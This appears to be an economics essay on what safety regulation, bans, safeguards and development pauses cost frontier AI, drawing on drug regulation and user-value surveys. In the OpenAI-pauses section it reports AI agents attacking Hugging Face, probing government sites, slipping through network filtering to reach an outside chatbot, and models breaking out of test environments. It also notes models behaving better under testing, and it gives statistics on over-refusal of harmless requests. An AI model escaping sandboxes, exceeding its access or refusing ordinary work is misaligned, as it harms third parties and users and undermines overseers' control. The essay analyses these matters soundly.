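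Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) called the second case "weak optimism" in *Robust Technology Regulation*. They found that taxing each further step of development can fail very badly when harms are rare and extreme. Each step without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident, so it keeps going until one happens.

Their solution in the 2026 paper is a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period. Below the cap, the developer pays no tax and can slow down or stop whenever it learns something worrying. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would advance the technology if it were in control and knew only what it knows now. It raises the cap as its evidence improves.

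Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better result in the worst case, across everything the developer might know or want. They also prove that, for a technology that advances in a finite number of steps, this is the only such rule the regulator won't later have reason to rewrite. However, the rule may not give the best result on average. If the developer has good private evidence that its technology is safe, the cap still holds it back until the regulator finds out, and society loses the benefits in the meantime.

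The proofs also don't establish where the cap should be. A regulator who learns mainly from use will raise this speed limit early, while one who learns mainly from tests will keep it low until the results arrive. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the pause proposed in 2023 had been premature, because larger models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. That is some evidence for learning by use, though a precaution against an unlikely disaster will usually look unnecessary afterwards.

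### What evidence would decide between the models

The models differ mainly on whether society can discover the harms of AI without using it widely. The answer probably depends on the harm. A developer can test before release whether an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software, but it can't easily test whether students who use the model for years will learn less. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well where the product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and badly where people change their behaviour in response to it. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

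Researchers could compile a record of harms that AI has caused, noting when someone first discovered each one and how many people were using the system by then. The record would favour waiting for tests if pre-release tests had found most of the serious harms, but if most came to light only after release, a longer wait would have caught few of them. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) points out that people often learn about a drug's risks once it is on the market, despite extensive testing.

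The number of users when a harm is discovered matters because it shows whether a small release would have been enough to reveal it. In the hospital example, suppose research can show nothing, but the group can try the system in a tenth of its hospitals for a year. If the trial always reveals a permanent loss of skills, it is worth $7.8 million, almost as much as waiting for perfect research. If a tenth of the hospitals gives only a tenth of the chance of detection, as in Gans's model, the trial is worth $0.6 million, because the group never learns enough to expand. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a similar middle course, in which the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted trial, and after a trial decides whether to release the system or withdraw it.

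Evidence on how easily a release can be reversed would also help. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published. Users may have come to depend on the model in both cases. Records of past shutdowns could show how quickly use fell and how much of the harm stopped.

Finally, researchers could check how people use the time a delay gives them. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence arrives simply as time passes. In a real waiting period, somebody has to run the tests. If nobody does, the delay postpones the benefits of AI without teaching society anything.

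## Is a frontier AI model enough like a drug for the comparison to hold?

Most of the evidence on what regulatory delay costs comes from drugs. To estimate the cost for AI, an analyst could take sales of AI models and apply the method that Philipson and colleagues used for the user-fee acts. The result could be too high or too low, depending on how AI models differ from drugs.

### Seven differences that change the estimate

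| | Drug | Frontier AI model | Drug-based estimate of the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | One or a few approved uses | Very many | Too low |
| Measure of benefit | Agreed endpoint, such as survival | None agreed | Too high |
| Who bears the risk | Mainly the patient | Often other people | Too high |
| After approval | Stays the same | Changes with updates | Too low |
| Pace | A decade or more to develop, then many years on sale | Months to develop, then about a year in use | Too low |
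| Alternatives during a delay | Sometimes none | Older or rival models | Too high |
| Further benefits | Mostly end with the patient | Feed into research | Too low |

These differences vary in size, so counting the rows doesn't show which way the total is wrong.

An AI model has many more uses than an angina drug, so reviewing it delays everything from translation to reading medical scans. Sales figures capture much of the value of these uses, because customers pay for a model whatever they use it for, but they leave out people who use a free version. The difference from drugs is also smaller than it looks, because doctors can prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, as they could with propranolol. The economist Alex Tabarrok notes on the blog Marginal Revolution that these uses need no proof of efficacy.

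The drugs in the 2005 study had passed trials that measured agreed outcomes, so their sales were a reasonable sign of some benefit. AI models have passed no such trials, and if some customers pay for AI tools that don't help them, sales overstate what customers would lose by waiting.

A risky drug mostly endangers the patient who takes it, while a misused AI model can endanger strangers. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute found that an attacker with little skill could use Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for extensive cyberattacks, and banks and hospitals are unprepared, according to the Civitas Institute, a Texas think tank. Side effects reduce a drug's sales by putting patients off, but AI buyers have little reason to pay less because of damage to someone else. An estimate based on sales that leaves out this damage will therefore overstate the net cost of delay.

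A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but developers keep changing their models. If a developer makes six updates a year and each one waits 30 days for approval, every improvement reaches users a month late, whereas a drug is delayed only once. Regulators can avoid some of this delay by accepting plans for future changes in advance, as the FDA does for AI medical devices (*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, 2026). But *Beyond P-Values* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance doesn't specify how to measure a changing device's safety and effectiveness over time. Updates also let developers fix some faults after release, so an early release is less harmful than a drug-based estimate would suggest.

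The pace of AI and the availability of substitutes probably matter most, with the fast pace raising the cost of delay and substitutes lowering it. Under the 2005 formula, a six-month delay reduces a drug's value by only about 1.5 per cent at a 3 per cent discount rate. The same delay would halve the period of use of a model that will be obsolete in a year whatever the regulator does.

Users waiting for a delayed AI model would still have the previous one. Suppose a user would pay up to $50 a month for the new model and $45 for the old one, and each costs $20 a month. The delay then costs this user $5 a month, rather than the $30 it would cost if there were no old model. Over six months the loss is $30, or about 8 per cent of the $360 in consumer surplus that the new model would have provided in a year. That is several times the drug formula's 1.5 per cent, but far less than the half that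 the user would lose without the old model. If the rule also makes every later model six months late, and each is a similar improvement on the last, the user loses about $30 every year.

Rival models are often close substitutes. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into an index of capability. GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 when OpenAI released it in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on sale since February, scored 156.6. Their margins of error overlap almost completely. Models with published weights were about four months behind the best closed models in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* gives a similar gap of 4–6 months on public tests, but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at 6–7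 months, so substitutes are less close in an area with some of the most serious risks. Users also can't switch to a rival's new model if the same rule delays it.

AI can also speed up research, including the search for new drugs. What a laboratory pays for a model doesn't reflect what the resulting discoveries will later be worth to everyone else, so sales understate the loss from delay. However, a developer can use an unreleased model in its own research unless the rule also forbids that, so a late public launch delays only part of the research.

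Estimates of drug loss are harder to apply to AI than estimates of drug lag. According to the forum post *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, roughly 50 to 90 per cent of the cost of developing a drug goes on quality and safety. A share that large makes it plausible that the 1962 amendments doubled the research cost of a new drug, as Grabowski and colleagues estimated. Javorsky notes that frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and a few weeks of outside testing would probably add a much smaller share to that cost.

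### When approval regulation works

Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of FDA deadlines, has also examined whether drug-style approval would suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) stress that approval regulation combines a veto with mandatory testing. They add that most of its cost comes from the required experiments, not the agency's decision. They take no position on whether approval regulation is efficient, even for drugs.

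Approval works for drugs partly because everyone can identify the product. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so the FDA can pool their experiences. But a customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to other software in ways that change what it can do. It is then unclear whether the result is a new product that needs approval or evidence about the original still applies.

Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Toxicologists have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate its probability from trials. Nobody can estimate the probability of some AI harms, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Developers look for dangers by "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but testers tend to try what they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the period before the 2008 crisis, when financial regulators ran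 stress tests that did not assume a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during tests than in ordinary use.

Finally, a regulator has to know what companies are doing. It is hard to run drug trials or sell a new medicine in secret, but a developer could train a model without announcing it, though the large data centres needed for training might reveal it. Even when regulators know about a product, they can struggle to enforce their demands. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI developers face far less oversight than banks do.

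An abandoned drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model and use it. Checking models only at release would miss that danger. If regulators also had to approve training, the delay would start earlier and might affect models that would never have gone on sale.

Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They think regulators could overcome both with experience, as they did with drugs. The US federal government began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from sale, and only later gained a veto over new ones. European regulators had been more lenient, but they moved towards the American approach instead of competing to be laxer. But drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI harms might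 occur before regulators have learned enough.

### Whether the product works

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA's methods suit particular AI products better than the general-purpose models underneath them. A reviewer can check whether a program finds tumours in scans, but can't list everything people will do with a chatbot. For general-purpose models, the report suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

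The FDA already reviews AI medical devices, and most are narrow enough for its staff to assess. But *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026) criticises the agency for clearing most of them as "substantially equivalent" to older devices, some of which have no AI, and for letting poorly validated products onto the market.

The AI Now Institute also argues that policymakers have concentrated on the harms of AI and neglected whether it works. The FDA considers both, since a drug with serious side effects may be worth approving if it treats a deadly disease. Analysts need evidence of whether AI works to estimate how much users lose from a delay, because users lose nothing by waiting for a product that doesn't work.

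For some uses, the benefit is already clear. Amodei notes that by June 2026, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Other uses are harder to judge from sales. An employer may be happy with a program that screens job applicants even if it rejects good candidates, and the rejected applicants have no influence on what the employer pays. The AI Now Institute stresses that the people who buy an AI system are often not the people it affects.

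Developers often report benchmark scores as evidence of what a model can do. Like a surrogate endpoint in a cancer trial, a higher score may predict a benefit but is not itself a benefit.

A review of AI could also produce evidence, as drug approval does. Drug companies must give the FDA large amounts of internal data, and the agency publishes its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. The AI Now Institute argues that AI needs something similar because developers have reasons to keep such information private. If hospitals learned from a review which AI tools work, that information would offset some of the cost of the delay.

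### The case against an "FDA for AI"

Chilson and Thierer's article in the Out of Control newsletter, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, argues against drug-style approval. It cites estimates that the beta-blocker delays caused thousands of deaths a year, and adds that the FDA slowed COVID-19 testing and for years kept companies from giving customers health information from genetic tests. These examples leave out the deaths that review prevented. Many of them also involve people, such as the AIDS protesters, who wanted to take a risk with their own health, whereas a hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to the risk.

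Chilson and Thierer say that officials are too cautious because the public blames them only for bad approvals. The FDA's history only partly supports this claim.

They then contrast the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often lasts. But the first figure runs from a drug's discovery to its approval, including research the company would have done anyway, while the second is how long a model stays in use. It would be better to compare the length of an AI review with the life of the model. The 30 days in Trump's voluntary order are about 7 to 10 per cent of that life, though a mandatory system might take longer. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) support approval regulation but warn that ordinary administrative procedures may be too slow for AI.

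Another objection in the newsletter is that approval would hold back many harmless uses to prevent a few dangerous ones. Amodei would limit testing to four kinds of danger, so reviewers wouldn't have to examine every use. That should shorten the review, but the harmless uses would still wait for it.

One objection is that regulation would reduce competition, because large companies can afford lawyers and delays while start-ups can't. Some researchers who are more open to regulation accept part of this. The AI Now Institute says that drug regulation has reduced competition, and Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few firms. A rule that applies only above a computing threshold would spare most small developers, though it could still deter those hoping to catch up with the leaders. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*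 (2026) includes the reply that plenty of regulated industries thrive, but an industry can thrive even if its newest firms struggle.

The courts have not settled whether the First Amendment allows the government to require approval for AI models. Chilson and Thierer argue that requiring it for tools that generate speech might violate the amendment. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text that people write with it, but not the model's weights. They expect courts to allow approval regulation anyway if it has proper procedural safeguards, although Congress would have to authorise it.

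Another question in the newsletter is who would define "safe". This is a serious difficulty, but it also exists without an approval system. In 2026, the government used export controls to force Claude Fable offline for weeks, though it had no public standard of safety. Londoño, who also opposes an FDA for AI, considers this informal approach worse in some ways, because the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds. The alternative to formal approval may therefore be unpredictable intervention instead of immediate release.

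Finally, Chilson and Thierer say that any safety evaluation must count the benefits people lose by waiting. They are right, but they don't estimate those benefits or the harms that a review might prevent, so readers can't tell from their argument which is larger. They also support giving cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful models. Early access helps defenders only if potential attackers have to wait, so even this proposal delays public access somewhat.

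### Which parts of the drug method carry over

An analyst can still estimate the cost of delaying AI by assuming the same stream of benefits arrives later. The analyst should compare each new model with the one people would otherwise use, and state whether the rule also delays later models. Research benefits need a separate estimate because sales don't measure them.

Counting both kinds of mistake also works for AI models, but the result depends heavily on the quality of the tests. In the earlier example of 100 products, a test that wrongly stops 20 good ones costs society $200 million. Each harmful product does $50 million of damage, so the test has to stop at least four of the ten harmful ones to make up for that. A drug trial might do much better, but if AI tests caught only three, society would be better off without them, even before counting the delay.

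Withdrawal rates, used to measure harm from drugs, don't work as a measure of harm from AI models. Companies seldom give up a profitable drug without a strong reason, but AI developers routinely retire models that work well. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-5, GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT but kept them available to software developers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. A count of withdrawals would include these models but miss a dangerous model with published weights, because nobody can recall it.

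Reports of specific harms would be more useful. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends a reporting system like the one for drug side effects, run by a regulator because companies that deploy AI may have reasons to hide problems. The regulator would have to pick out rare, severe incidents from a large number of minor ones. Under-reporting could be even worse than it is for drugs, because a doctor usually knows which medicines a patient has taken, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used AI.

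## What have safeguards, bans and late launches cost so far?

Safeguards, bans and late launches have already imposed some of the safety tax on AI, so researchers can measure parts of it directly. The best evidence is on how much ability models lose in safety training. There is less evidence on lost access, and it comes from a month-long national ban, several late launches in Europe, and two pauses at OpenAI. Economists have also surveyed users about how much AI is worth to them, which an analyst needs to know to put a price on a delay.

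### Ability lost to safety training

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 on answers that people had written, then on people's rankings of the model's own answers. Judges preferred a small InstructGPT to an original GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. But the training lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss that Long Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax in their 2022 paper on the model. They reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training, though some losses remained. The new training used under 2 per cent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

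More recent measurements concern reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three of these, all built on the same Qwen model. They trained each one on 1,000 harmful questions paired with suitable refusals. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, put a short, fixed line of reasoning before each refusal, while the other, SafeChain, used long reasoning. The researchers then tested the models on maths and science, and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions drew a harmful answer.

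The table shows the results for their main model, s1.1-32B, in per cent.

| Stage | Competition maths | Graduate-level science | General maths | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
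| With SafeChain added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but average accuracy fell by 31 points, leaving the model worse at these tests than before it learned to reason. The model may have learned from the short examples to stop reasoning early, even on maths problems. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by 7 points.

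The other two models, LIMO32B and DeepSeek32B, each lost about 15 points on the science test with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, LIMO32B lost 8 points and became no safer, as its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. DeepSeek32B lost one point, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost so little on the science test because the SafeChain examples came from a closely related model and resembled its own reasoning.

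Small differences in these scores mean little. The competition maths test has 30 questions, so the drop from 40 to 30 per cent represents three fewer correct answers. SafeChain had reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests, while Huang and colleagues found losses on all three tests they used.

The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, so almost the whole tax in this experiment was weaker performance. Researchers have since tried to reduce it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parts of a model most important for reasoning and trains the rest to refuse. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects training questions of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for answers that can be checked. It counts the tax as zero if the model reasons at least as well after safety training as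 before. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that such methods had reduced the loss but that a slight one remained.

These experiments use a small amount of data to train a finished model to refuse some requests. Commercial developers can combine safety training with other training and adjust both to reduce the losses. Outsiders can't measure the remaining loss without a copy of the same model that hasn't had safety training. The losses of 7 and 31 points therefore show how much performance can fall with simple methods, and the losses in commercial chatbots may be much smaller.

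### Harmless requests refused

Safety training can also make a model refuse a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, which tests for this with 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright. It refused 14 per cent without its standard safety instructions, so most of the refusals came from a few sentences that anyone running the model could change.

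The researchers chose those prompts to cause mistakes, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Anthropic has published figures from real traffic. In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested filters that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, mainly to block help with weapons. The filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and each request needed 23.7 per cent more computing. Anthropic announced a newer version in January 2026 and reported that it needed about 1 per cent more computing and refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests.

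How much a user loses from a refusal depends on what they do next. Someone who rewords the question and gets an answer loses a few seconds. A biologist whose ordinary work keeps triggering the filter might lose most of the tool's value, but that loss would barely change an average over all requests.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted until OpenAI responded to them in late April. The ban gave economists a rare chance to see what happens when people suddenly lose an AI tool.

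Kreitmeir and Raschky studied Italy's ChatGPT ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They subtracted the change in output elsewhere from the change in Italy over the same period, to remove the effect of anything that slowed programmers across Europe, such as a shared holiday. Italian output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered.

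Output recovered while the ban was still in force, so programmers must have found a replacement for ChatGPT or regained access to it. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for tools that bypass internet censorship rose, as did the use of one such tool, Tor. They concluded that programmers had lost time setting up workarounds.

Losing half of two days' output is equivalent to losing one working day per programmer. Applying that initial fall to all of the ban's roughly 18 working days would have given an estimate of nine lost days, so the first days of a ban can be a poor guide to the rest of it.

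The size of the initial fall is also hard to explain. ChatGPT was four months old, and Kreitmeir and Raschky noted that nobody had reliable data on how widely people used it. The ban could have halved output only if most programmers depended heavily on ChatGPT or spent much of those two days trying to regain access.

Their second study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), measured the quantity and quality of code from more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The average fall in the first study therefore doesn't apply to every group. Beginners may have been accepting poor suggestions from ChatGPT, or spending time on it instead of coding.

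Programmers also still had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The second study lists Claude and Google's Bard as available, although Google did not officially open Bard to the European Union until July. The two studies therefore estimate the effect of losing one AI tool while others remained, and provide little evidence of what a ban on all of them would cost.

### Late launches in the European Union

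The best-documented late launches in the European Union came from privacy and competition law.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition |

Bard reached EU users almost four months after Americans and Britons. Google had planned to launch it there in mid-June, but postponed the launch to mid-July after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had not yet seen Google's assessment of the privacy risks. The regulator clearly caused about one month of the delay, and the rest may have come from Google's own schedule or its caution about EU privacy law.

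Meta AI launched in Europe 18 months late, but again the law caused only part of the delay. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. It said that an assistant without local data would be second-rate and that it couldn't launch one in Europe yet. The version it released the following March had not been trained on EU users' data. Meta could presumably have released something similar earlier, so some of the delay was a commercial decision.

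Apple's case gives the clearest evidence that a particular law delayed a launch. The company blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to work with competitors' products. EU regulators had applied the act to the iPhone's operating system but not to the Mac's. European Mac owners could use Apple Intelligence in American English from October 2024, while iPhone owners waited five months longer. The iPhone launch came in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so many Europeans would have waited until then for a version in their own language anyway.

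The EU's main safety law for AI, the AI Act, began imposing duties on developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, after all three launches. A company might hold back a product because it expects a law, but these three companies pointed to other rules. Their delays therefore don't measure the cost of AI safety rules, though they show that large companies will sometimes delay launching in a market of about 450 million people when they find its rules uncertain or unwelcome. A study of the AI Act would need to look at later launches and separate the Act's effects from those of privacy law, competition law and translation.

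### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, until it had better controls. On 7 August it said it would slow the development of Astra, its next model, until the right safeguards were ready, because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

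OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. The largest planned run and many of the training and testing jobs involving Astra were still on hold.

The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training used a gap in network filtering to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. *OpenAI Again Pauses Frontier Model Training* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today, reported that ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running, but that the company abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one. Training resumed on 1 October,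 according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI wrote that the work after the Hugging Face attack had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Only part of the cost can be worked out from what it disclosed.

Astra was on sale by 11 September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Even if the model was ready on 7 August, customers waited at most five more weeks, which is a rough upper limit on the delay from the safeguards. The true delay might be much shorter, since OpenAI may have had other work to finish, or somewhat longer if the July restrictions had already slowed development.

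OpenAI also now uses automated systems to check models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. It says these systems use about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity they monitor, so if that activity costs $10 million, monitoring adds about $2 million. The percentage varies widely between jobs and doesn't apply to everything OpenAI runs, so multiplying it by the company's whole computing bill would overstate the cost.

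The cost of the idle chips is unknown. If a paused run would have used 50,000 chips that each rent for $2 an hour, two weeks of their time would be worth about $34 million. But a company can move chips to other work. By 11 September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan. Chips freed by a pause could therefore have been quite valuable, if OpenAI was able to use them to serve customers.

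The cost of the abandoned run is also unknown, because OpenAI has not disclosed how far the run had got or how much of the work it could reuse. It is also unclear how much the pauses delayed the models that came after Astra. The first pause lasted two weeks, and the second ended 11 days after the incident that prompted it. A later model could be delayed by less than the length of the pauses if researchers worked on other parts of it in the meantime, or by more if they had to repeat work.

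Some of this cost would have arisen even without any concern about AI safety. A company that discovers its own software breaking into other people's systems has to stop and repair its security, if only to avoid lawsuits. The repairs also benefited others. While testing its new defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers have since released fixed versions.

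OpenAI also says that pausing hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Much of OpenAI's loss is a gain to the rivals that win its customers. Society loses only to the extent that the rivals' models are worse or cost more to run.

Anthropic bore costs of a different kind after its own models broke out of test environments. Beijing Business Today reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training. The engineers' salaries would give a minimum estimate of the cost, but nobody can estimate the value of the products they would otherwise have built. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to pause again. Companies could make future estimates much easier by publishing how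 much computing and staff time each pause uses.

### What users say AI is worth

Most people pay nothing for AI, so sales don't measure what they would lose in a delay. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans received about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. Its suppliers earned about $7 billion in US revenue, according to their Wall Street Journal article, which Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes. In a set of slides, Collis calculates the surplus by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month for 12 months.

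The $98 comes from a survey in which Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked each user whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The share who refuse each sum gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value. The question is what people would accept to lose AI because they already have it. Paying users would also save their subscription fee, so their answers are net of it.

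The $97 billion estimate may be too high for 2024 because it seems to combine that year's number of users with a valuation from 2025. The 2026 paper dates the $98 average to a July 2025 survey, and that survey's median, $3.39, fits the demand curve in Collis's slides. A smaller survey, of 502 people in December 2024, found a median of 52 cents.

| Survey | Average value per user per month | Median | Users | Surplus per year |
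|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98.00 | $3.39 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion by July 2026. The average value per user fell slightly after March, so all of the growth after that came from new users.

A minority of users account for most of the total. In March 2026 half of users said they would give up AI for a month for less than $12, but 12 per cent said they would refuse even $500. The researchers counted each of these refusals as exactly $500, so this group contributes about $60 of the $124.50 average. The true average could be much higher if some of them would also have refused $5,000. It could also be lower, because nobody had to give up AI and people often overstate values in hypothetical questions. The estimate also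 leaves out the profits of AI companies and any harm to other people.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff looked for the effects of AI in national statistics (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appeared small so far, and that the recent rise in productivity probably had causes that predate generative AI. Most companies were using AI lightly or not at all.

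The two findings are compatible. GDP leaves out most of the value of a free chatbot, especially when people use it at home. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) calculates that $97 billion was about 0.33 per cent of American GDP in 2024. Even if statisticians had counted all of it, a rise that small would be hard to distinguish from the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

The small effect on productivity suggests that a short delay in the past few years would have reduced measured output only slightly at the time. It could still have postponed later gains, because companies often need years to reorganise their work around a new technology. Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

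### The gain over the best alternative

It would be easy to take the $172 billion, divide by 12, and conclude that delaying a new AI model by a month costs American consumers $14 billion. That would be a serious overestimate, because the survey asked about losing every AI tool at once. As with the user who would pay $50 for a new model and $45 for the old one, a delay costs only the gain over the best alternative:

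Cost to users per month = number of users × (value of the delayed product − value of the best alternative)

Both values are net of price. The result depends on what the rule holds back, because that determines which alternative is left.

If a rule delays one company's model, users can switch to a rival. Respondents used an average of 2.6 AI products, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one, which the researchers took as a possible sign that the tools are close substitutes. A typical user might therefore lose very little if one of them were unavailable for a month.

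If a rule delays every new model, the best alternative is the previous generation. In the survey, the average monthly value per user rose by $26.50 in the eight months to March 2026, or roughly $3.30 for each month of progress. If all models had been one month behind, the average user would have lost roughly $3.30 a month for as long as the models stayed behind. For 115 million users, that is about $0.4 billion a month.

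If a rule removes all generative AI, people fall back on search engines, books and colleagues, and the full $124.50 applies.

| What the rule holds back | Best alternative | Cost to US consumers per month |
|---|---|---|
| One company's model | A rival's model | Probably small |
| Every new model, by one month | The previous models | About $0.4 billion |
| All generative AI | Tools without generative AI | About $14 billion |

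The middle estimate is rough. Some of the rise in value probably came from people learning to use AI better, which they could have done with older models. After March, the average value fell slightly even though developers kept releasing stronger models. The same method would have put the gain from those models at zero or less. Consumer surveys also miss most of the value to businesses and researchers. A mathematician working on a problem that only the newest model can solve has no close substitute, and could lose far more than $3.30 from a month's delay.

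A product's full value is still the right measure when nothing similar can replace it. Hausman could reasonably count the whole surplus from a new telephone service if customers had no other way to get it. The same may be true of an AI model's first use in a field, but it is much less often true of the next version of a chatbot.

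## What would the current proposals to slow frontier AI cost?

Most of the proposals made in 2026 would let companies keep selling today's AI models but slow the research that produces the next ones. The cost of these proposals depends on which computing they restrict, how long they restrict it, and what companies would do with it instead.

### What each proposal would restrict

In August 2026 a forecasting group offered the US government four options, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*:

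- Pause: companies would use all of their computing to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The group gives no length and sees this as a stopgap.
- Minimum shares: at least 70 per cent of computing would go to outside customers and 25 per cent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable.
- Lag: companies could use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
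- Risk cap: outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1 per cent a month.

Companies would have to publish the safety research because regulators can't easily tell it from capability research. If a company used its safety share to improve its models, it would have to publish those results too, and its competitors could use them.

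The group has since published a more detailed version of the minimum-shares proposal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies devote no more than 15 per cent of their computing to capability research from January 2027, and that auditors check how they use it. They estimate this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

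The cost of the risk cap is the hardest to estimate. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. If assessors gave in to commercial pressure, they would approve almost everything, and the cap would cost little but provide little protection. If they insisted on convincing evidence, the cap might amount to a pause.

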